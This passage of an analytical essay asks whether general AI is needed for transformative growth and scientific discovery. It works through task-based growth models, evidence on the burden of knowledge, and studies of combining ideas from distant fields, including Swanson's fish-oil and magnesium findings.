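Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that growth needs general machines. Combine harvesters and spot-welding robots are narrow, and machines like them took over most of those tasks. The 1950 scenario suggests that growth depends on people continuing to make tools for new tasks, as well as improving existing ones. They did so throughout the period, but income per person grew by about 2 per cent a year, no faster than in the decades when electricity was slowly spreading. A defender of the requirement claim can reasonably say that growing several times faster would take something new.

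Jones and Tonetti then ran their model forward, with automation and research each speeding up the other. If machines keep improving at the rate typical of private business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income means the equations no longer describe a real economy, but it does show how fast the feedback has become. Charles Jones's May slides give somewhat higher figures, with growth of 13 per cent in the fast case, compared with just under 10 per cent in the March draft.

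In the slow case, having 3 per cent of tasks that machines can never do makes no visible difference for 75 years. In the fast case, growth is several times its historical rate by 2040, while people still do some essential tasks. So in this model, AI can bring a transformative benefit before machines can do every task.

### Unlimited software

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices at lightning speed but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He estimates that with unlimited software Americans would be just 2 per cent richer, since software makes up about 2 per cent of the economy. The general formula is that making tasks with a share *c* of total costs infinitely productive multiplies output by

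(1/(1−*c*))^(*s*/(1−*s*))

At *s* = 0.5 and a small *c*, the percentage gain roughly equals the cost share. At *s* = 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer, unlimited software adds less than 1 per cent. The estimate covers only the tasks that software does now. It leaves out the gain from software that could do a lawyer's job, because that job counts as labour today.

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy. With an elasticity of 0.3, making this work infinitely productive enlarges the economy by about 19 per cent, as much as nine years of ordinary growth would. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives the same figure. The calculation leaves displaced cognitive workers idle. If they all moved to physical tasks, doubling the labour there, and were as productive as the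 workers already there, the formula would give a gain of about 48 per cent.

This result is a problem for the claim that transformative benefits require general intelligence, because a system that did all cognitive work with infinite productivity would be more capable than most definitions of general AI require. The best reply is that the calculation leaves out new ideas, which general AI is mainly supposed to provide. Daron Acemoglu's estimate, which is lower still, leaves them out too. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025) note in *AI in Science* that he predicts a productivity gain of at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, but explicitly sets aside the possibility that AI changes how science is done.

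### Growth that explodes despite bottlenecks

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research in several sectors at once. Ideas get harder to find, so progress slows unless research effort keeps growing. Automation increases that effort, and two feedback loops amplify it: advances in one sector speed up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. If the loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, growth explodes. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the other sectors produces a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. The researchers write that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation advances fast enough.

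The task model helps explain how that is possible. Suppose that people do a share *h* of equally important tasks, that everyone has moved to those tasks, and that machines do the rest without limit. Output is then (1/*h*)^(1/(1−*s*)) times what it was when people did everything. For *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.5, this is the ceiling of 100 from the worked example. If *h* shrinks by 1.7 per cent a year, which is roughly its historical rate in American business, the ceiling rises by about 2.4 per cent a year at an elasticity of 0.3. If *h* halved every year, the ceiling would rise 2.7-fold every year at the same elasticity, even though the tasks done by people would still limit output.

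Economists disagree about which of these cases AI research will resemble. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that the share of work only people can do may shrink too slowly, so that it eventually determines the pace of progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) is more open to acceleration, citing estimates that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if research stayed as productive as it has been and no other bottleneck appeared. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) present a model in which growth becomes explosive once capital can accumulate, even though the last tasks are automated slowly.

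In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI fully automates software research but automates very little elsewhere. Full automation includes choosing the problems and dealing with surprises, so the system would be doing open-ended research in at least that field. Under the tool premise, no narrow tool can do this. The result therefore weakens the idea that AI must do everything before growth takes off, but doesn't show that bounded tools would be enough.

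### Two critics of the slow forecasts

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises an earlier version of the Jones and Tonetti paper. In their model a new idea helps with every task, whereas he expects companies to direct innovation at the tasks that are holding them back. He also objects that the model assigns each task to either people or machines, when people often work with AI on the same task. Better machines could then make people more productive at the bottleneck. Both objections help the case for narrow tools. For example, a drug company that can't find enough patients for its trials has a strong reason to buy a tool for recruiting them.

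Other changes Coey proposes favour general AI. He would add digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment, and a separate feedback loop in which AI improves AI. He also doubts that relationships estimated from the past forty years will hold if AI makes it easier for scientists to find and recombine earlier work. He admits that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them, and he doesn't estimate how much they would add.

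The blog Bayesian Investor disagrees mainly about timing. It expects robots to be able to do general labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. It argues that the remaining weak links would mostly be things other than human labour, such as energy, so the elasticity would no longer matter. However, the elasticity would still determine how much an energy shortage reduced output. A better argument is that companies can build power stations much faster than a population can grow or people can become more skilled.

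The blogger expects growth to break with the historical trend because, about a decade ago, AI shifted from systems for single tasks to systems whose learning transfers between tasks. So the blogger criticizes the slow forecasts but agrees with the requirement claim about speed, because they expect growth to be fast as a result of AI becoming general. The evidence is stronger for computer work, where AI completes longer and longer tasks, than for physical work, where the blogger relies on some demonstrations of robot dexterity.

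### How much rests on the elasticity

The table repeats the worked example with other elasticities. Each entry is the factor by which the group's output rises, and the ceilings are the values when the tools for the nine tasks are infinitely productive.

| Elasticity | Nobody moves | Ceiling | Everyone moves to the tenth task | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 13 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 26 | 27 |
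| 0.5 | 9.2 | 10 | 53 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 39 | 1,000 | 72 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 63 | none | 79 | none |

Jones and Tonetti base their choice of 0.3 partly on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which they quote as 0.3 to 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks should be lower because those estimates include the effect of machines taking over tasks. They also note that computers' share of business income has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 per cent since 2000 while computing power has grown enormously, as one would expect with an elasticity below one. This is reasonable evidence about the whole economy in recent decades, but much weaker evidence about research, where tasks include choosing a question and designing an experiment. A task that is essential now may also stop being essential within twenty years if someone finds a method that doesn't need it.

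Agrawal and colleagues instead multiply a research team's productivity at generating questions, generating ideas, designing experiments and testing. This is equivalent to an elasticity of one, so a tool that made design alone 100 times more productive would make science 100 times more productive. Few people would believe that of a field that has to wait for clinical trials. Agrawal and colleagues themselves expect human judgement to remain important, and they consider a doubling of growth, from 2 to 4 per cent, transformational. Still, their formula shows that a model can include every stage of research without any stage capping overall productivity.

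The elasticity matters less if automation is fast. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes if a measure of its feedback exceeds one. The measure is approximately (0.5 + *x*/(1−*s*))/3, where *s* is the elasticity and *x* is the percentage of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. In the slow case, *x* is 1.7, so the measure is about 1 at their elasticity of 0.3 and 1.3 at 0.5. A modest increase in the elasticity can therefore turn slow acceleration into an eventual explosion. In the fast case, *x* is 4, and the measure is 1.5 even if the elasticity is zero.

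These models therefore support the claim that transformative benefits require general AI as a claim about speed, and mainly for economic growth. If the elasticity is well below one, growth can become many times faster only if machines quickly take over most essential tasks. General AI might make this happen sooner than separately built tools would, but the equations give the same result for one general system and a thousand narrow ones if they do the same tasks equally well. If some tasks always needed people, the models would rule out only unlimited growth. With 5 per cent of tasks in that category and an elasticity of 0.3, infinite productivity in all the others would still make incomes about 3.6 times higher, which would change how people live.

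A low elasticity is also a problem for defenders of the claim, because any task that AI can't do then limits output more, whether the AI is narrow or general. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks of this kind. A system that can do any intellectual task may still be unable to rewire a house or calm a patient with dementia.

The models are less informative about cures. Conversable Economist suggests that better health may matter more for human well-being than AI's effect on growth, but an average elasticity for the whole economy can't show which step is delaying a treatment for Alzheimer's disease.

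## Statistics on how much one researcher can know

Economic models can estimate how much a task left to people would limit output, but not how well people do it. The burden of knowledge is a reason to expect people to get worse at integration, since the amount to learn grows faster than working lives do. If they do get worse, that would support the people premise.

### Longer training and narrower expertise

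Benjamin Jones (2008) observes in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* that a company can sell a machine in a day, but a researcher can pass on expertise only to someone who spends years absorbing it. As the amount to learn grows, researchers can study for longer, which leaves less time for research. They can also master a smaller area, but then they need colleagues to carry out their ideas. Jones gives the example of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who was probably the only person in the world who did.

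Jones looked for signs of both responses in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. To measure specialisation, he calculated how likely people who patented alone were to switch to a different technical class in their next patent. That probability fell by about 6 per cent a decade. He also matched about 56,000 inventors with public records of their birth dates. Among those who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years a decade. The age figures are the least reliable, because he could find birth dates for only 7.5 per cent of American inventors, all of whom had at some point received a patent without signing the rights over to an employer or anyone else.

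Trends like these could have many causes, so Jones also compared fields. He estimated how much knowledge lay behind a patent by counting the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. In fields where this count was higher, teams were larger and solo inventors changed fields less often. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices.

But inventors in nearly every field got their first patent at about 29, whether they worked on X-rays or furniture. This similarity is odd if some fields take much longer to learn. Jones explains it with a model in which people avoid harder fields until the lack of competition there makes up for the extra work. Expected incomes then become equal across fields, and so does the amount people invest in education. In a harder field, the same education covers a smaller part of the subject. The explanation is plausible,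 but Jones built the model to account for the pattern, so the fit isn't independent evidence for the model.

The trend in age also appears among the most successful. Jones (2008), in *Age and Great Invention*, found that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors were about six years older at the time of their achievement at the end of the twentieth century than at the start. He estimates that among Americans the typical age at which they began productive research rose from 23 to 31, and the peak from about 30 to nearly 40, with no later gain to offset the lost years. Part of the trend reflects an older population, but after adjusting for field and country of birth, he attributes about 60 per cent of it to a change in when people do their best work. Jones used the world wars to test whether training was the cause, since researchers whose training the wars interrupted had to make it up afterwards.

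The burden can also fall. Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age dynamics in scientific creativity*, found that the age of Nobel-winning work varies more over time than between fields, and that physicists were unusually young while quantum mechanics was emerging. According to their figures, reported by the radio station WFIU (2019), 78 per cent of the physicists were under 40 when they did the work in 1934, but only 19 per cent were after 2000. Medicine, where people make the boldest claims for AI, shows much less change. Jones and Weinberg found that achievements before the age of 30 became rarer there, but found no other substantial trend (Kellogg School of Management, 2011).

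### Mathematics after the Soviet Union

The average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. The share of mathematics papers written by teams also rose, from 19 to 57 per cent, and mathematicians need very little equipment, so expensive equipment can't fully explain the growth of teams. Email and cheaper travel also made it easier to work together, and people who would once have been thanked in a footnote are now often listed as authors.

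*Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) uses the collapse of the Soviet Union to separate the burden of knowledge from these other causes. Soviet mathematicians led the world in some subfields, such as partial differential equations, but their government kept much of the work secret and restricted travel and foreign publication. After the collapse, mathematicians elsewhere suddenly had much new work to learn in those subfields and less in others. Email became cheaper in every subfield, so it can't explain differences between them.

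The researchers compared papers from the 20 years before and after 1990, leaving out any with Soviet authors. In subfields where the Soviets had been strong, the average team grew from 1.34 to 1.78 people. In the others, it grew from 1.26 to 1.55. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated the additional growth at 8 per cent. It began only after 1990, and mathematicians in the affected subfields also cited more Soviet work and specialised more. Soviet emigrants might have caused some of this by competing for jobs, but the pattern also held in Japanese journals, and few emigrants went to Japan.

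This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but it also suggests the effect may be modest. Team size in the other subfields grew about 70 per cent as much as in the Soviet-strong ones. Some of that shared increase may come from the ordinary growth of knowledge, which the comparison can't detect because it affects both groups. The result is also about how mathematicians organised their work, and larger teams aren't necessarily less productive. American mathematicians whose research overlapped with the Soviets' did become less productive afterwards, but new competitors, as well as new theorems, may explain the decline.

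### Falling research productivity

If the burden of knowledge is holding science back, each researcher should be contributing less. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures this by dividing the rate of growth that research produces by the number of researchers. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. An earlier version of the paper, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2018), estimated that research productivity across the US economy halves every 13 years.

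Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on that version, questions why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark. Suppose a group of researchers adds one unit of output to an economy every year. That is 1 per cent growth when the economy produces 100 units, but half a per cent when it produces 200. By this measure their productivity has halved, although they contribute as much as before. The decline still matters for a defender of the requirement claim who promises several times faster growth, because that promise is about percentage growth.

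Jones's model shows why growth figures can't tell us whether the burden of knowledge is responsible. In simplified notation, its long-run growth rate is

*g* = (1 − *d*)*n* / (1 − *r* − *bk*)

Here *n* is the growth rate of the number of researchers, and *d* measures how much they duplicate each other's work. Existing knowledge makes new ideas easier to find if *r* is positive, and harder if *r* is negative because the easy ideas have already been found. The parameter *b* measures how much a researcher's output depends on breadth of expertise, and *k* is the percentage change in that breadth for each 1 per cent of growth. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 2 per cent a year and nobody duplicates work. If *r* and *bk* are both zero, growth is 2 per cent. It drops to 1 per cent if *r* is −1, because ideas are running out, or if *bk* is −1, because each researcher knows less of the field.

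The career data suggest that the burden of knowledge explains only part of the decline. If careers end at 65, starting at 31 instead of 23 shortens them by about a fifth. Even if the lost years had been twice as productive as later ones, losing them would reduce lifetime output by about a third over a century. If each inventor had worked on as many patents as before, larger teams would have reduced patents per inventor by about a quarter between 1975 and 1999. The decline, a halving every 13 years, amounts to more than 70 per cent over the same period. The burden could explain more of it if narrower expertise also makes each idea less valuable, as Jones allows, but these counts don't measure the value of ideas.

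The online essay *Against the Burden of Knowledge* rejects the explanation altogether. Astronomers once had to learn Ptolemy's system of circles moving on circles. After Copernicus, they could improve on his model by replacing circular orbits with ellipses, without learning the old system. Jones himself mentions scientific revolutions as a possible escape, and the young physicists of the 1930s may be an example. But revolutions can't be planned, and one in physics doesn't reduce how much immunology a biologist has to learn. The essay is more persuasive about other causes of falling productivity, such as wasteful scientific institutions and growing obstacles between an idea and a finished product.

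### Checking what the tools produce

Defenders of the requirement claim can extend the burden of knowledge argument to AI. Specialised tools produce more results than anyone can read, and someone still has to judge them and work out what they mean together. On this view, as the tools improve, the person combining their results becomes overwhelmed, until only a system that understands all the fields can keep up.

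Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, supports part of this. It argues that AI has made ideas easy to produce, while testing them remains slow and expensive. Thang Luong, who led the company's work on a system that writes mathematical proofs, expects "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. These are the opinions of people who build AI systems, and the essay doesn't measure how long a review takes.

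The accuracy of results matters more than their number. If checking one result takes *h* hours and a share *p* of the results are correct, finding each correct result takes *h*/*p* hours of checking on average. If each check takes ten hours, that is 1,000 hours when one result in a hundred is correct and 50 when one in five is. Producing ten times as many results at the same accuracy doesn't change this time, but filtering out most of the incorrect ones greatly reduces it. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, scores the algorithms it generates and keeps only the best, so nobody has to read the rest.

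Tools can also make expertise unnecessary. Biologists used to get most protein structures from crystallography, which takes years to learn. Someone who uses a structure predicted by AlphaFold doesn't need to know how to grow a crystal, and AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of the prediction, which helps biologists decide when to rely on another method. Something similar happened with Kinect, Microsoft's motion-sensing camera for video games. When hackers opened it up to other uses, motion sensing suddenly became much cheaper for researchers. According to *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, the cheaper technology replaced some specialists in the area and made it easier for people from other fields to join in. They came in through researchers with broader knowledge, so people still connected the fields even though a narrow tool had reduced the need for specialists.

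Other output is much harder to use without expertise. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, says that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole report. It may take an expert to catch it. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, could judge the system's answers unusually well because his team had spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance and had not published the result. Within two days Co-Scientist gave him five possible explanations and ranked his team's first, but someone who hadn't done that work would still have had to test them.

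Neither kind of check clearly requires general AI. A narrow program can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, though a person still has to make sure that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. In biology, the check is usually an experiment, and the cells take just as long to grow whichever kind of system proposed it. Either a general or a specialised system might choose better experiments, which would raise *p*.

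People would also have to check general AI's work, unless they trusted it enough to act on its conclusions without reading them. That trust may be harder to earn than trust in a narrow tool. Developers can test AlphaFold on thousands of proteins whose structures are known, but open-ended research has no comparable set of known answers. Google DeepMind says that getting AI to judge its own confidence reliably in this kind of reasoning is still an unsolved problem.

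One clear advantage of general AI over human researchers is that a model trained in a field can be copied in minutes, while each person has to learn the field from the beginning. Narrow tools share this advantage, but only one field at a time. A general system could cover many fields at once and look for connections between them without waiting for the right specialists to meet.

Statistics on careers and teams can't show that this advantage is essential, because they describe people who had neither kind of AI. Those people adapted by studying longer and working together. Research took more time and more people, but it continued. Anyone who argues that only general AI would make research fast enough needs evidence that important future discoveries depend on connections between fields, and that teams of specialists with good tools would take too long to make those connections.

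## Statistics on combining knowledge from distant fields

Thomas Edison said he got the idea of lighting homes with electricity by combining his light bulb with the existing system for distributing gas. Researchers can use databases of papers and patents to check how valuable it has been to combine ideas from distant fields, and who has done it.

### More pairs than anyone can test

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) presents an economic model in which researchers produce new ideas by combining old ones, much as plant breeders cross varieties. The online essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates this with small numbers. A stock of 100 ideas forms 4,950 pairs. If researchers test every pair and 1 per cent of them work, they gain 49 ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new, and testing those produces about 60 more ideas. Growth is slow for a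 few rounds and then very fast, with 1.6 million new pairs in the sixth round and 153 million in the seventh. If each test costs $1 million, the seventh round would cost about seven times the US GDP of 2020.

From then on, having more ideas to combine makes no difference, because researchers can't test all the pairs they already have. Weitzman concluded that growth is limited less by our ability to generate new ideas than by our ability to turn them into something usable.

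A general AI would therefore have to choose better combinations or test them with fewer resources, not just suggest more of them. Good researchers already choose somehow. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that useless combinations never entered his mind. No system, however intelligent, could try every combination, since just 266 ideas can form about as many combinations of all sizes as there are atoms in the observable universe.

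### What highly cited papers combine

In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Uzzi and three colleagues measured how unusual the combinations of journals cited were in 17.9 million papers from all fields of science. They listed every pair of journals that appeared together in a paper's references. To find out how often each pair would occur by chance, they shuffled the citations by computer, keeping the number of citations to and from each paper the same. Each pair's z score is its real count minus its average chance count, divided by the standard deviation of the chance counts. In 1980, papers cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* together with *Experientia* far more often than chance would predict (z = 21.55), and together with *Life Sciences* far less often (z = −17.67).

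The team called a paper highly conventional if its median score was in the upper half for all papers. They called it novel if its tenth-percentile score was below zero, meaning that roughly a tenth or more of its pairs were rarer than expected by chance. A hit was a paper among the 5 per cent most cited over eight years. The table gives the percentage of papers from 1990 to 2000 that became hits.

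| | Not novel | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| Less conventional | 2.05 | 5.33 |
| Highly conventional | 5.82 | 9.11 |

The most successful papers were thus mostly conventional but had a small unusual part. Unusual papers without this conventional base did hardly better than average. The patterns were similar in other decades and in separate analyses of 243 fields.

This suggests that combining knowledge from distant fields may not require a mind with expertise in many of them. A specialist already knows most of what such a paper draws on, and other people can often supply the distant part, which may be a single method or result. Among papers with three or more authors, 49.7 per cent were novel, compared with 36.1 per cent of single-author papers, and the larger teams' papers were no less conventional overall.

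Fleming (2001) found in *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search* that patented inventions with unfamiliar components or combinations were less useful on average but varied more in usefulness, so they included both more failures and more breakthroughs. He treated the patent office's technical subclasses as the components and measured usefulness by how often later patents cited the invention.

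Unfamiliar combinations of knowledge can be less useful on average than familiar ones and still produce breakthroughs more often, if their usefulness varies more. Suppose, for illustration, that the usefulness of familiar combinations follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, while unfamiliar ones have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4. If a breakthrough is anything above 16, about 1 in 740 familiar combinations and 1 in 44 unfamiliar ones qualify. But 16 per cent of unfamiliar combinations score below 4, compared with almost none of the familiar ones.

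Fleming's results also fit the pattern of a mostly conventional base. According to AcaWiki's summary of his paper *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search*, familiar components made inventions more useful, and the most effective inventions seem to have been very new combinations of them.

### Surprise and outsiders

In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, Shi and Evans (2023) measured novelty by how poorly a model of ordinary research predicted each paper. They used nearly 20 million biomedical papers, about 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. For each paper, they considered the combination of keywords that describe its content and the combination of journals it cites, which they call its context.

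Their model assumes that scientists combine things that are popular and close together. It gives each keyword or journal *i* a popularity *r*ᵢ and a set of probabilities *θ*ᵢ𝒹 of belonging to each of several hidden fields *d*. The expected number of papers with a given combination is

*λ* = (Σ𝒹 Πᵢ *θ*ᵢ𝒹) × Πᵢ *r*ᵢ

where Π means that the terms are multiplied together. Suppose there are two fields and a paper cites four journals, each with a probability of 0.9 of belonging to the first field and 0.1 of belonging to the second. The sum is 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴, or about 0.66. If a journal with the reverse probabilities replaces one of the four and is equally popular, the sum drops to about 0.07. A single distant journal has made the combination nine times less likely.

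In biomedicine, papers with the most surprising contexts were four times as likely as a random paper to be among the most cited 10 per cent of their year, and those with the most surprising content were twice as likely. When both were highly surprising, nearly half the papers reached the top 10 per cent. The most surprising patents were twice as likely as a random patent to be hits, but context mattered less for patents.

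These results seem to favour much bolder combinations than Uzzi's do. Part of the difference may come from the formula, because a paper that is conventional except for one distant source can count as very surprising.

To see who wrote the surprising papers, Shi and Evans also compared scientists with unusually varied careers, teams whose members came from an unusual mix of fields, and what they call expeditions, in which scientists publish in a field far from their own. In biomedicine, papers from the most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. Varied careers and mixed teams also raised the chances, but less steeply. Often, specialists in one field brought an approach that was new to people working on a problem in another, so success across distant fields has not depended on one person mastering both.

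However, the specialists had to know that the problem existed. A mathematician can't help with an immunology problem she never hears about, and the data don't include expeditions that nobody made. General AI might find such opportunities systematically, but so might a narrower tool that only told researchers in one field about problems in another.

### What citations leave out

Citations are a poor measure of a combination's value. They depend on a field's size and citation habits, and a paper that interests researchers in two fields has more people who might cite it. Studies that measure interdisciplinary work in other ways have had mixed results. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* describes a study of Dutch physicists in which interdisciplinary programmes had less impact than those at the core of physics, although the gap narrowed when the researchers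 used relative measures of impact.

A frequently cited invention also need not be a new kind of idea. *The double-edged sword of recombination*, by Kaplan and Vakili, used the text of patents to identify those that started new topics. These were more likely to come from searching within a narrow field than from combining knowledge across many fields, while economic value came from both novelty and broad combination. One of the researchers told Knowledge at Wharton that most highly cited patents were not truly novel in this sense. The result counts against the assumption that a conceptual breakthrough needs knowledge of many fields. Deep work in one field may be what reveals a finding that existing ideas don't explain.

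A reference list can also fail to show where an idea came from. Newton used his new calculus to develop his laws of gravitation but presented them in accepted geometry. Similarly, Shi and Evans found that modern scientists cite sources similar to the journal they publish in far more than distant ones, probably to satisfy reviewers. The conventional part of a successful paper may therefore partly reflect how scientists present their work rather than how they think.

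The most serious problem is survivorship, since the databases contain only work that got published or patented. Suppose 1,000 teams try nearby combinations and 1,000 try distant ones. The nearby projects produce 500 papers, of which 50 are hits, and the distant ones produce 100 papers, of which 30 are hits. Distant papers are then three times as likely to be hits, even though only 3 per cent of distant projects produce one, against 5 per cent of nearby projects. Nobody knows the real figures, because abandoned projects leave no comparable record. Shi and Evans acknowledge the survivorship problem, and expect the success of surprising papers to depend on how sceptically reviewers treat them.

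If projects that combine distant fields do usually fail, a program that rules out a bad combination in an afternoon could make it worthwhile to try many more. The program would need a good test for one kind of combination, such as whether a molecule binds to a protein, but it wouldn't necessarily need general AI.

### Fish oil and magnesium

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed that finding a connection between two fields can take very little understanding of either. In Raynaud's disease, small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. Medical papers reported that patients tended to have thicker blood, platelets (the cell fragments that start clots) that clumped together more readily, and vessels that narrowed too much. Other papers reported that fish oil thinned the blood, made platelets less likely to clump and helped vessels relax.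 Hardly anyone had cited the two sets of papers together. In 1986 Swanson connected their findings and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

A small controlled trial in 1989 gave him partial support. Fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not for those whose Raynaud's came from another disease.

In *Migraine and Magnesium* (1988), Swanson reported eleven neglected connections between the two. One involved spreading depression, a wave of reduced activity that crosses the surface of the brain. Some papers linked it to migraine, and others reported that low magnesium makes it easier to trigger. Some later trials found fewer migraine attacks in people taking magnesium to prevent them, but others did not.

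The general procedure is simple:

1. Choose a disease and collect the papers about it.
2. List the terms that appear in their titles, such as "platelet aggregation".
3. Collect other papers whose titles contain those terms.
4. List the substances in the second set that never appear with the disease.
5. Rank the substances by how many terms link them to it.

Swanson did much of the early work himself, with ordinary searches of medical databases. He and Neil Smalheiser, a medical researcher, later automated much of the matching in a program called Arrowsmith.

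A person still had to choose the disease, discard linking words too general to mean anything, read the papers, decide that the idea deserved a trial, and run one. Matching words can't show whether a substance would help or harm. If fish oil had thickened the blood, the same words would have linked it to Raynaud's. These two examples are famous because they looked promising, so they don't show how many useless suggestions such a search produces for each good one.

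Swanson's procedure counters part of the argument that connecting distant fields needs general AI. It is a narrow tool because it only matches words, yet it can cover any pair of subjects. General intelligence was needed only to judge the results, which Swanson could do for a few candidates at a time.

The procedure finds only connections whose two halves use the same terms. It misses cases where two fields describe the same mechanism in different words, or where a method in one field would solve a problem in the other but the two share no vocabulary. Finding these connections requires some understanding of meaning.

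### Predicting combinations and searching across fields

Later systems, including the model that Shi and Evans used to measure surprise, try to predict which concepts scientists will combine next. When tested on keywords, that model picked a combination that researchers went on to publish over a random one more than 95 per cent of the time in each of their three collections. However, random combinations are easy to reject, and the model is best at predicting what people would probably have done anyway. The biggest successes came disproportionately from combinations it rated unlikely, but it can't simply recommend those because they also include all the nonsensical ones.

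*Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* describes a system that combines a map of how concepts are linked with a language model that writes research proposals. One hundred research group leaders evaluated the ideas. The researchers note that their map includes only concepts that occur at least nine times, so it may miss emerging ones, and that some opportunities involve more than two concepts. They used expected citations as a proxy for impact, so their forecasts have the same weaknesses as that measure.

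Language models can help with differences in vocabulary between fields. *Cross-Disciplinary Knowledge Retrieval and Synthesis* (Volkova, Bautista et al., 2025) describes BioSage, a system that searches nearly 586,000 papers from medicine, computer science, biology and other fields. One component routes questions, others retrieve and summarise papers, and prototype components translate terms between fields and draw conclusions. The paper reports that BioSage outperformed plain language models and simpler search systems by 13 to 21 per cent.

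BioSage's test across fields uses 116 multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from papers on biology and AI. One asks which deep-learning models can separate densely packed nuclei in images of cells. A biologist who knows to ask this can use BioSage to avoid a long search through an unfamiliar literature. But the answer has already been published, so the test doesn't show whether BioSage could find a new connection, as Swanson did. The system isn't clear evidence for narrow tools either, because it runs on broad language models such as GPT-4o.

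### Why companies might still stay close to home

Even if AI made distant connections easy to find, companies might not pursue them. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci model firms that choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. In their model, distant combinations succeed less often but add more knowledge and earn more. A successful firm has a monopoly until the next innovation replaces its product.

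In the simulation, AI does a share *α* of research tasks, and the success rate of combinations at distance *d* is proportional to exp(−*d*/(1 + 2*α*)). Going from no automation to full automation roughly doubles the success rate at a distance of 1 and multiplies it by more than seven at a distance of 3. This increase alone would lead firms to attempt more distant combinations.

Their rivals have the same tools, though. The model also assumes that a distant discovery opens up more opportunities for others, so the firm that makes it loses its monopoly sooner. In simplified notation, firms choose the distance at which

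*h* = *s* + *k* × *H*/(*r* + *H*)

Here *h* is the percentage gain in knowledge from going slightly further, and *s* is the percentage loss in the success rate. The last term is the loss from faster replacement. It depends on the yearly rate of innovation *H*, the discount rate *r*, and a number *k* that measures how strongly distant discoveries attract rivals.

In the main simulation, *k* is 1 and *r* is 0.05. The last term is 0.5 if an innovation arrives every 20 years on average, and about 0.91 if one arrives every two years. Automating the first half of the tasks lowers *s* from 1 to 0.5, but automating the second half lowers it only to 0.33. Once the cost of replacement rises faster than *s* falls, firms return to nearby combinations.

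In the main simulation, the reversal happens when AI does about 80 per cent of research tasks. It happens at about 25 per cent when distant discoveries are assumed to be more valuable but also to attract more rivals. The researchers chose these values to illustrate the model, so the percentages aren't forecasts. If distant discoveries opened up no more opportunities than nearby ones, the reversal would never happen. Knowledge can keep growing faster after the reversal, because smaller discoveries come more often.

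Like the growth models, this one treats general and narrow AI alike. Its obstacle to distant research is commercial, so greater intelligence wouldn't remove it. A public funder that didn't depend on monopoly profits could still pay for distant combinations. In the model, firms choose research that is too close to existing knowledge, from society's point of view, whenever each discovery adds less than about 172 per cent to the stock of knowledge. Almost any real discovery would meet that condition.

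Joshua Gans, who co-wrote *O-Ring Automation*, gets nearly the opposite sequence in two 2025 papers, *A Quest for AI Knowledge* and *Growth in AI Knowledge*. According to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, AI in these papers fills gaps between things scientists already know. Weak or moderate AI makes it easier to work in well-understood areas, so scientists do more incremental research. They choose more novel questions only when AI is capable enough, and growth can then slow because their knowledge is spread more thinly. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Gans varies how capable the AI is, while Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci vary how much of the work it does.

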